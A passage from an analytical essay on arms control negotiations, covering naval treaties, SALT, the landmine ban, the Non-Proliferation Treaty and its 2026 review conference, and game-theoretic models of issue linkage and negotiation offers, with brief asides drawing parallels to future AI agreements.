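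Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. It accepted this partly because Britain, the United States and Japan agreed not to add to their fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, though not Hawaii or Singapore. A fleet fights less well far from a dockyard, so without strong bases in the western Pacific, the American navy could not use its full strength near Japan. With 60% of the American tonnage, Japan therefore had more than 60% of the strength the United States could use there.

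The American negotiators were also reading Tokyo's telegrams. They knew Japan would accept 60% if it had to, as long as the bases stayed as they were, so they had no reason to offer more.

The Americans may not have given up much by this promise, since Congress had been reluctant to pay for fortifying Guam. Still, it mattered to Japan. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, argues that the clause was meant to make the western Pacific a zone of peace but also made Japan the dominant military power there.

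The Washington naval conference left smaller ships outside its main limits. France refused a tight limit on submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the ships that would have to hunt them. So the conference set no ceiling on the total tonnage of cruisers, the fast, medium-sized warships that scouted for fleets and protected or attacked merchant shipping. According to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, the only restrictions were that no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches.

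Most existing cruisers were smaller than the ceiling, but a navy that built below it risked facing larger enemy cruisers, so the maximum became the standard. By 1930 Britain and Australia had together built or started 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Japan 12. The United States began later, and in 1929 Congress approved 15 more.

The three navies tried to stop this race at Geneva in 1927 and failed. Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes. The Americans wanted fewer, larger ones, partly because they had few bases in the Pacific and needed long-range ships. The promise not to fortify islands had therefore made it harder to agree on cruisers. The simple model in which each issue's value is independent of the others leaves out this effect.

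At London in 1930 they succeeded, by dividing cruisers into two classes at a gun size of 6.1 inches:

| | Heavy cruisers | Light cruisers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 tons | 143,500 tons |
| Britain | 146,800 tons | 192,200 tons |
| Japan | 108,400 tons | 100,450 tons |

This was a trade between the American and British navies. The Americans got more of the large ships they valued, and the British more of the small ones. Japan got the 70% of American tonnage it wanted, but only in light cruisers. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits.

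The London treaty closed the gap by setting heavy cruiser quotas for Britain and Japan that matched what they had already built or started. This rewarded the countries that had built heavy cruisers fastest.

Designers soon found the next gap. Japan laid down light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which it later replaced with 8-inch guns, and the United States answered with fifteen-gun ships of its own. Earlier, the Washington treaty hadn't counted aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons, so Japan began one designed to fit under that figure. The London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, brought small carriers under the limits and barred them from carrying guns above 6.1 inches.

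The Washington treaty still seems to have prevented more shipbuilding than it diverted into heavy cruisers. All the heavy cruisers in the American quota together weighed about as much as five battleships, while the treaty had stopped more than ten capital ships. A cruiser was also a poor substitute in a fleet battle because it couldn't survive a battleship's guns.

The balance is worse on security. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States was then free to fortify Guam and the Philippines, but building bases would take years and need support from Congress. Japan could start building large battleships almost at once. In practice, the concession on bases lasted longer than the limit it had helped secure.

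### Launchers without warheads

SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles, had a larger gap. Its interim agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit bombers or the number of warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the launcher figures as 1,054 silos for American land-based missiles and 1,618 for Soviet ones, with separate caps on submarine launchers.

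That omission mattered because of the MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads and aims each at a different target. The American force had stood at 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine missiles since 1967, 1,710 in all. During the 1970s the United States completed the replacement of 550 of the land-based missiles with a model that carried three warheads, and 496 of the submarine missiles with one that usually carried about ten. If every other missile counts as one warhead, the total comes to

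(550 × 3) + (496 × 10) + 664 = 7,274.

The force had more than four times as many separately aimed warheads as missiles, though the United States had not added a launcher. The Soviet Union followed, and about 300 of its heaviest missiles, which could carry ten warheads each, gave it some 3,000 warheads.

In this case the permitted activity served the same purpose as the banned one, and arguably did more harm. When both sides have equal numbers of single-warhead missiles, an attacker must use at least one missile for each one it destroys. An attacker with ten warheads on each missile could hope to destroy several silos with one launch, so each side had more reason to fear a first strike.

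But the treaty isn't to blame for all 7,274. The United States had tested MIRVs before the talks began and would have deployed them anyway. The reference article *SALT Treaties* says that the talks opened a year late, in 1969, and that the Americans used that year to develop a system the Soviet Union wouldn't have for another five years. They had little reason to trade away that lead. Henry Kissinger, who ran the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

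The freeze probably still did some good. The Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each silo it didn't dig left one fewer place to later put a missile with ten warheads.

SALT II, signed in 1979, partly closed the gap. EBSCO's *SALT I and SALT II treaties* lists a ceiling of 1,320 on missiles with multiple warheads, of which 820 could be land-based, and limits on how many warheads each type could carry. But by 1979 both sides had built most of what the treaty allowed, and the Senate never approved it.

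### A ban that refused exceptions

In September 1997, the drafters of the landmine convention met in Oslo and had to decide whether to accept exceptions so that the United States would join. The convention prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The Americans wanted to keep using these mines in South Korea to slow a North Korean invasion. They also wanted to keep the ones that stop people from clearing anti-tank mines by hand. *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban* (Garamone, 1997) reports that the Americans also asked for nine years to phase the weapons out. The Institute for Policy Studies describes five amendments, which the Americans presented as a package and said were a condition of their signing.

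The other governments rejected it, 89 countries adopted the text, and Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, the drafters refused mainly because they didn't want loopholes and were reluctant to exempt expensive "smart" mines, made mostly by the United States, while forbidding poor countries the cheap ones they could make themselves. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign for the ban, had said earlier that year that she wanted a treaty "without exceptions, reservations or loopholes", according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*.

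The American request was defensible on the harm test alone. Few civilians live in the strip between the two Koreas, and a mine that disables itself after a few days is less likely to kill a farmer ten years later. So *f* was probably small for both exceptions. But other governments also had borders they feared for, and each could have asked for its own exception. If the drafters had allowed mines with a strong enough military purpose, they would have had to decide which countries' purposes qualified.

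When the United States refused to sign the landmine ban in 1997, Time reported that human rights groups had wanted its signature mainly to put pressure on other major states, and that Russia, China, India and others were now unlikely to join. The conference's president, Jacob Selebi, predicted in The Irish Times' *US refuses to sign landmine ban treaty* that the Americans would join in a few years. As of late 2026, the United States, Russia, China and India had still not joined.

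Nonetheless, 162 countries belong to the convention. The Irish Times put casualties at 25,000 a year in 1997, while Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives at least 6,929 for 2025. These figures are at best weak evidence that the strict version worked, because they are very different kinds of count, and mine clearance and the end of several wars must explain much of the fall.

Then members began to leave, the first to do so since the convention entered into force in 1999. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five are near Russia. RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026), a Russian news explainer, quotes Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, on his country's long border with a state that had never joined. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return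 to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028.

Ukraine couldn't lawfully leave, because the convention doesn't let a state at war withdraw until the fighting ends. Ukraine announced a suspension instead, which the convention doesn't provide for either. It has been making and using mines, including some that it drops from drones.

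A ban with no exceptions can still fail over the use that an exception would have allowed. A state that wants mines for one border has to leave the whole treaty, and is then free to use, make and sell any anti-personnel mine anywhere. Polish officials have already talked of exporting mines to allies. A narrow exception for defending a border against a non-member might have kept some of the five in the treaty and bound by its other obligations.

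That doesn't show that the drafters were wrong in 1997. An exception of that kind would have been open to dozens of members for nearly three decades, and it's easy to imagine many of them using it. The exceptions the United States asked for would have done nothing for Finland's border. But the American request still looks relevant to the Gator system, which mixes anti-tank and anti-personnel mines and is the sort of weapon the 1997 exception would have covered. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports evidence that American forces may have used Gator anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026.

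### Whether the gap closes

The value of a limit with a gap also depends on how long the gap stays open. If it stays open for a fraction *c* of the period that matters, the condition becomes *b* > *c* × *s* × *f*. Suppose *b* is 10 and *s* × *f* is 15. The limit does more harm than good if the gap never closes, but it is worth having if the parties close the gap before two-thirds of the period has passed.

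The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests, and that gap took far longer to close than the eight years the navies took to cap cruisers. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1988 six countries proposed amending the 1963 treaty into a full ban, but any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. Governments adopted the text of a comprehensive ban in 1996. By then the Soviet government had stopped testing on its own in 1991, and the American government had done the same in 1992.

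Part of the difference is who wanted each gap kept open. By 1930 all three governments were paying for cruisers they would rather not have built, and the Depression had begun. But weapons laboratories depended on underground testing, and the Joint Chiefs had made continued testing a condition of supporting the treaty. An exemption that a government uses to win over its own military is likely to be hard to end, because ending it breaks the deal that got the treaty ratified.

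It therefore helps to put some ceiling on the permitted activity from the start, even a loose one. But limiting the size of each cruiser, and not the number, encouraged navies to build cruisers of the maximum size. A ceiling on the compute used for each training run of an AI model could create the same problem. The 1960 compromise on nuclear testing would have left only small underground tests unrestricted, a much narrower gap than the one the powers accepted in 1963, but it required inspectors.

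In the preamble of the 1963 treaty, the three governments declared that they were determined to keep negotiating until they had ended all tests. The preamble set no deadline, and nothing in the treaty depended on whether they succeeded.

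## Weak promises in exchange for strict limits: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and after

In 1968 the same three governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also promised further negotiations. This time they wanted other countries to renounce nuclear weapons in return.

The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. France and China didn't join until 1992. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear state. Four articles of the text, which appears in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a page of the United Nations disarmament office, contain most of the bargain:

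| Article | What members undertake | How others can judge compliance |
|---|---|---|
| II | Non-nuclear states will not make, receive or control nuclear weapons | Inspections under Article III |
| III | Non-nuclear states accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency | The agency's reports |
| IV | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and will help each other do so | No standard for how much help is enough |
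| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament | No deadline, list of measures or inspector |

The United States and the Soviet Union saw Articles II and III as the treaty's core limit. Article VI is much broader. It covers every member's nuclear arsenal and, by referring to "general and complete disarmament", even ordinary armies, but it only requires members to negotiate.

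### How the promises became so loose

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that such a treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

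American officials expected other countries to object. In a State Department memorandum from that April, they described those countries' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status" (Burr, 2018, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*). American allies shared this fear. Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the Americans that non-nuclear countries would be hard to convince unless the treaty contained a commitment to disarm.

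India and Sweden asked for the most. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) reports that they wanted a package that tied non-proliferation to specific measures, such as a full test ban and an end to producing material for bombs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that this would make a treaty impossible.

Mexico asked for less. The Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* describes how its diplomats used their newly negotiated treaty for a nuclear-free Latin America to strengthen their position in Geneva. On 19 September 1967 their ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed a separate article on disarmament talks. He accepted that insisting on specific measures would amount to opposing any treaty, and he called his own article an "imperfect obligation".

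The superpowers accepted the idea and then weakened the text:

- Castañeda wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance". The American delegation warned Washington that other states could use this phrase at a later conference to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their obligations, and it disappeared.
- His draft listed a test ban, an end to making nuclear weapons and the destruction of stockpiles. An American negotiator thought the two superpowers could never agree on any list. They also disagreed about whether to mention verification, and settled on "effective measures".
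- He gave the nuclear powers a "duty" to promote peaceful nuclear energy elsewhere. Neither superpower would accept a duty, so the final text has members "facilitate" exchanges and cooperate.
- His article on disarmament bound only the nuclear powers. The final one applies to every member, so it no longer singles out the states with something to give up.

In February 1968 the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained that the nuclear powers' obligations had become considerably weaker. She got "at an early date" added to the text and "nuclear" inserted before "disarmament". The State Department wanted these changes mainly because they would win votes among non-aligned countries.

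The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, had been more willing than the Americans to include a disarmament article. He remarked that "we will be negotiating here for many years", so there was no harm in saying so in the treaty. A promise so easy to make is a weak reason to expect disarmament.

Most non-nuclear states still had good reasons to sign. Harries argues that they thought the inequality unjust but feared the spread of nuclear weapons more. They had a poor alternative to signing, since refusing the treaty might have left them with nuclear-armed neighbours. Many also had American protection. But China had tested a bomb in 1964, and India wanted to keep the option of building one, so it rejected the treaty. *NPT@50*, the Indian defence institute IDSA's history of the decision, quotes India's complaint that the disarmament promise had "no sanction behind it".

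### Reviews and an expiry date

The drafters gave dissatisfied members two ways to press the nuclear powers. Members would meet every five years to review how the treaty was working, and after 25 years they would decide whether to extend it.

British officials planned to tell West Germany that the reviews would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones. Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden tried to make a lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, but the other negotiators refused. A disappointed member could therefore do little at a review except block the final document.

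The treaty's expiry date offered more potential leverage. West Germany and Italy had both objected to a permanent treaty, and in 1995 the non-nuclear members could at last withhold something the nuclear powers wanted, an indefinite extension. They agreed to it in return for a stronger review process and further promises, including one to finish the comprehensive test ban by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the ban has still not entered into force.

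Harries thinks the extension turned an uneasy compromise into a permanent arrangement. The non-nuclear members gave up their best source of leverage, which was the threat to let the treaty lapse. They did so partly because the treaty also restrained their neighbours, so letting it lapse would have hurt them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause that makes its ban on new nuclear states depend on disarmament, and such omissions are common. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the termination rules of several arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found that none lists specific conditions that would end the whole treaty. The rules mostly set out how a single state can leave.

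### What each side got

The treaty has 191 members, counting North Korea, whose withdrawal is in dispute. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Kennedy feared in 1963 that 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Of the four beyond the original five, India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty. North Korea joined it in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

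The gap between 25 and nine is encouraging, but the treaty doesn't explain all of it. Kennedy's figure was a warning rather than a careful forecast. American guarantees gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped stop programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. Countries that didn't want nuclear weapons were also the most likely to sign. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tried to correct for this difference between members and non-members, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

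Article IV's promise of peaceful technology also caused disputes. Iran and others argue that it gives them a right to enrich uranium, which can fuel either a power station or a bomb. The United States has never treated that right as equal for everyone. In 1988 it confirmed that Japan could separate plutonium, which also has both uses, but it worked with other suppliers to restrict exports of centrifuges.

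The worry behind those restrictions dates from the treaty's beginning. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes American officials warning in 1968 that a country could legally get close to a bomb while in the treaty, then withdraw and build one quickly.

Burr says that Washington and Moscow have cut their arsenals by 85 per cent from Cold War levels. But most of the cuts came with the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to show that Article VI caused them. The nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

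Members have argued about Article VI since the first review in 1975. Non-nuclear states complained that the treaty's duties had fallen mostly on them, as Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* records. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave them some support. The judges unanimously found a duty to complete disarmament negotiations as well as to hold them, as Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who had helped negotiate the treaty, pointed out. But the opinion was advisory, so no state could enforce it.

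In July 2017, 122 non-nuclear countries adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and Burr thinks disappointment over Article VI contributed to its support. It entered into force in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty doesn't remove any warheads, and its members have mostly repeated a promise they had already made in 1968. It may still increase political pressure on the nuclear powers.

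### The 2026 Review Conference

The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did the previous two. These conferences work by consensus, so a few governments can block the result. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied.

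This time a dispute over Iran blocked agreement. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* says that the United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected that the drafters had dropped a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United States also complained about inspectors' lack of access. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Iran had not let the International Atomic Energy Agency into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025.

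The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what he removed or softened in the hope of agreement. The cuts included a call for a successor to New START, criticism of governments modernising their arsenals, and the statement that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) calls the remaining document "very modest".

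Elbahtimy wrote in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that an agreement seemed within reach until the end. If so, many non-nuclear members may have been willing to accept very little on disarmament once again. But Viet never submitted the last draft for adoption, so no delegation had to agree to it. Some may have kept quiet about the disarmament section because they expected the dispute over Iran to block the document anyway.

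On the last day, the United States proposed adopting seven paragraphs on how to run future reviews separately, to save them. Japan agreed, but Russia and China refused, and China objected to picking out part of a package. The members therefore lost some procedural reforms along with the rest, much as the Hague conference lost its thirteen agreed articles.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes, even though they can't ignore them. Focusing less on them might make it easier to agree on a document, but it wouldn't give non-nuclear states more power over nuclear ones. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still finds divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty's obligations remain in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

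### One promise kept and another forgotten

Governments made a similar promise in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and they eventually kept it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and for that reason many diplomats wanted a single ban on producing them. In 1968 Britain proposed to deal with biological weapons first. Few generals relied on biological weapons, and a chemical ban would require difficult inspections of an industry that also makes many ordinary products.

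The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected to a separate biological treaty because they feared it would reduce the pressure for a chemical one. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty. Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention offered the objectors some reassurance by committing members to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement to ban chemical weapons and destroy existing ones.

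The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention left out chemical weapons, but its members promised to keep negotiating a ban on them. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention 21 years later, in January 1993. It requires members to destroy their stocks and lets inspectors check military sites and chemical plants.

Article V of the 1971 Seabed Treaty has had no such result. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban all military uses of the seabed, but the United States wanted to keep the listening devices it used to track submarines. They agreed to prohibit only nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and only beyond twelve miles from the coast, a limit borrowed from the contiguous zone in the 1958 convention on the territorial sea. In Article V the members promised to continue negotiating further measures against an arms race on the seabed, but no further treaty has followed.

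Wording explains part of the difference. Article IX named a specific result, so anyone could see whether it had been achieved, whereas Article V mentioned only "further measures". The Biological Weapons Convention also required its review conference to examine progress on chemical weapons. But precise wording was not enough for nuclear testing. The preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recalled the earlier promise to end all nuclear tests, yet governments took another 28 years to agree on a text.

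The bigger difference is probably that the promise to give up chemical weapons became easier to keep, because by the late 1980s they added little to what the superpowers could do with nuclear and conventional weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, which showed that poorer countries could acquire them. The superpowers now saw a ban as a way to restrain others. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, and in 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep a small reserve.

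The nuclear powers have not lost interest in nuclear weapons in the same way. On the seabed, the United States still wanted its listening devices, and nobody was building the weapons that a stricter treaty would have banned. A government that accepts a promise of talks should therefore ask whether the other side might later want the result for its own reasons. Three cases can't establish this as a rule, and it's unclear how much Article IX mattered. It gave supporters of a chemical ban something to cite, but Iraq's attacks might have led to a treaty without it.

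Although governments kept the weak promise, the Soviet Union, one of the main parties, broke the strict limit, the ban on biological weapons. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. Russia admitted this in 1992.

### Using one issue to enforce another

Inspections can reveal cheating, but other states still have to make it unprofitable. Suppose that a government gains *G* once by breaking a rule, and then loses *L* in every later period because others stop cooperating with it. Discounted by *δ*, as in Fearon's model, its future losses add up to *L*(*δ* + *δ*² + …), so it complies if

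*L* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *G*.

If *δ* is 0.8, the future counts for four times one period's loss. Linking a core limit to a periphery can then make both rules hold, even if the core would fail alone:

| | One-time gain | Loss per period | Total future loss | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Periphery alone | 2 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Both linked | 12 | 4 | 16 | Yes |

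The linked row assumes that if the government cheats on either issue, others stop cooperating on both. A government that cheats on one might then as well cheat on both, so the two gains add up. On the periphery, the government loses 8 by cheating and gains only 2, and linking uses that slack to cover the shortfall on the core. Linking also makes the deal work for less patient governments, since the linked deal works with a *δ* of at least 0.75, while the core alone would require at least 0.83.

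Economists have made this argument about companies that compete in several markets. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows that meeting in more than one market can help firms sustain collusion, but makes no difference if the markets and firms are all alike. Similarly, adding a second issue to a treaty would not help if it had the same weakness as the first.

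Linking can also spread a breakdown. If the gain from cheating on the core rises from 10 to 15, the core fails whether or not the issues are linked. The periphery survives if there is no link, but with a link the government compares a gain of 17 from cheating on both issues with a loss of 16, and abandons both. The link in this example works only while the gain from cheating on the core is 14 or less.

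A negotiator may not know how tempted the other side will be to cheat. Suppose that compliance on the core is worth 80 points to the other side and compliance on the periphery 20, and that the gain from cheating on the core will be 15 with probability *p* and 10 otherwise. Keeping the issues separate secures 20 points. Linking them yields 100 with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise, so linking is better if *p* is below 0.8. A negotiator should be more careful about linking if the periphery is valuable in itself, or if a false accusation on the core could end cooperation on the periphery too.

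Slow detection weakens the link as well. If others take two periods to notice secret cheating on the core, the government collects 10 + 8 = 18 points, and the delay reduces the punishment on both issues from 16 to 12.8. This is one reason a convention without inspections could do little to stop the Soviet biological programme.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the model fairly well. A country caught building a bomb can lose foreign fuel and equipment for its power stations, which gives it another reason to comply. But civilian technology can also make a bomb easier to build, which raises the gain from cheating. If this effect outweighs the threat of losing supplies, the concession weakens the limit overall. Sharing the benefits of advanced AI could create a similar problem.

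Article VI fits the model badly, because the model works only if the other side will carry out its punishment. Non-nuclear states could punish the nuclear powers for not disarming by leaving the treaty, but they would then have to worry about their neighbours' bombs. Harries considers a mass withdrawal over stalled disarmament practically out of the question. The nuclear powers can see this, so the strict limit on non-nuclear states does little to enforce the weak promise to disarm.

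### Do weaker terms bring in more members?

Governments often defend loose terms by saying that stricter ones would keep countries from joining. Political scientists call this a trade-off between participation and *depth*, which is how far a treaty makes its members change what they would otherwise do.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, warned that high compliance can indicate a shallow treaty, because states easily obey rules that require little of them. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they used a formal model to argue that a few states that want deep cooperation should write the rules and admit more reluctant states later. If everyone joins at the start, the reluctant states help set the terms and the agreement is shallower.

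Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments depends on all members adopting the same policy. Suppose two governments would cut a weapon by 50 per cent and a third by only 10 per cent. If all three must accept one figure, admitting the third may reduce everyone's cut to 10 per cent. If each can have its own figure, the first two can still cut by half.

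The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its two classes of members different duties, which helped the superpowers accept it but made the other members resent it. Different duties are harder to allow when the core limit is a complete ban, because a lower standard for one member is then an exception to the ban.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, tested whether deeper treaties attract fewer members, using countries' decisions to join more than 200 global environmental treaties. They examined separately several features that people tend to group together as depth. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect. Assistance to members and procedures for settling disputes were associated with wider membership.

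These results suggest that a government needn't give up inspections to get more signatures, and that it may do better to offer help. But negotiators may include tough monitoring only when they already expect countries to accept it, which would make monitoring seem to deter countries less than it does. The results may also not carry over to arms control, because environmental inspectors don't usually ask to see military bases.

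Membership of the arms treaties points in a similar direction. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most demanding inspections of the treaties in this section, and it has 193 members. It also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave countries with a chemical industry a reason to join. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections and slightly fewer members. The Seabed Treaty probably asks the least of its members, but it has only about half as many, because most countries were never going to put nuclear weapons on the seabed and had little to gain from promising not to.

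## How the other side reads an offer, and when a package should be split

Governments can trade a concession for a strict limit only if each knows roughly what the other values, but each has good reasons not to reveal this. In the earlier model, where A weights the core and the periphery 80 to 20 and B weights them 40 to 60, the full trade gives A 80 points and B 60. But if B learns A's weights, it can demand half the core as well as the whole periphery. That would leave A with 40 points, no worse than no deal, and raise B's total to 80.

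The Americans had this kind of advantage in 1921, when they knew from Tokyo's telegrams how small a fleet Japan would accept. Governments sometimes volunteer their fallback positions, as Chile and Finland did in front of the British in 1930, but many prefer to bluff.

If both sides bluff, they can miss the trade. Suppose A claims to value the two issues equally, and B claims to put 60 points on the core and 40 on the periphery. B seems to care more about the core than A does, so a mediator who believed them both would give B the core and A the periphery. But the periphery is really worth only 20 points to A, so A would have to refuse, and it couldn't explain why without admitting what it wanted.

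In *Relational Barriers*, an essay on peacemaking, Bland and Ross (2008) describe how secrecy and bluffing of this kind leave the two sides less to divide. They add that one side often has to concede first, without being certain that the other will follow.

### Letting the other side choose

A negotiator can learn about the other side's priorities by offering several packages at once, all worth the same to itself. A could offer these three:

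| A's share of the core | A's share of the periphery | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-eighths | None | 70 | 65 |
| Three-quarters | Half | 70 | 40 |
| Five-eighths | All | 70 | 15 |

B will choose the first offer, and A will learn from this that B cares more about the periphery. *MESO Negotiation Strategies and Negotiation Techniques*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, recommends such offers partly for this reason.

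The offers can also reveal A's priorities. Between the first package and the last, A loses a quarter of the core and gains the whole periphery. If B realises that A values the packages equally, it can work out that the core is worth four times as much to A as the periphery. But B still doesn't learn how little A would accept, which would be more dangerous to reveal.

Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019) compared such sets of offers with a single package in six experiments. Negotiators who offered a choice did better for themselves, partly because recipients saw them as more sincere about wanting an agreement. Joint gains were also larger, because a set of offers was more likely to include one that gave the recipient a good starting point.

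A government that needs a complete ban can vary its packages less, because it would have to include the whole ban in each one and change only what it offered in return.

Offers that cover several issues may be especially useful between rivals. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) presents them as a way for negotiators who don't trust each other to reach joint gains. A negotiator who won't answer a direct question about priorities may still reveal them by accepting cuts on one issue and resisting cuts on another.

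### Bargaining over many issues at once

In principle, A could offer every possible package worth 70 points to itself and let B choose. B would pick the one it liked best, and the result would be efficient even if A knew nothing about B's weights. The hard part is deciding how many points to ask for. If A asked for 90 instead, the best package available would be worth 30 to B, and B would walk away.

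Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, identified conditions under which negotiators can solve this problem. Even if they don't know how much each part of a deal is worth to the other side, they reach an efficient agreement in every equilibrium if they know enough about the total gain available and can make a wide enough range of offers. They don't need a mediator who knows how likely each set of priorities is. Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, supported the theory with laboratory experiments.

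The total value of a deal can be easier to predict when it covers many issues, because the errors partly cancel out. Suppose a deal on one issue is worth 10 points, give or take 5. If there are 25 such issues and the errors are independent, the total is worth 250 points, give or take 25. The uncertainty falls from 50% of the value to 10%.

In arms control the errors probably aren't independent. A government that underestimates how much the other side distrusts it will be wrong about inspections, missile numbers and timetables, and adding more issues won't correct that. Rivals may also not know whether any deal would leave both better off.

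In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) ran a laboratory experiment in which people had to work out the price of a deal and which issues it should cover. They often traded the efficient set of issues despite lacking information about individual issues, but good agreements depended heavily on being able to bundle issues together. More information led to more agreements when there was little to gain, but it could backfire by encouraging people to take bigger risks. Full openness about priorities therefore might not help, even if governments could arrange it.

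Private soundings are a more traditional remedy. A retired official or an ambassador can ask, without committing anyone, what would happen if one side dropped a demand. But the other side then has to guess whether the visitor speaks for the government. Soviet leaders relied partly on such soundings in 1987.

### The same proposal from a different leader

A government may understand an offer and still distrust it because of who made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger named this tendency *reactive devaluation* in 1988, and Ross's *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995) discusses it.

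In an early experiment, Stillinger and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in both American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They described the same plan to everyone but varied who had supposedly proposed it:

| Supposed author | Respondents who thought the plan favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
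| The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

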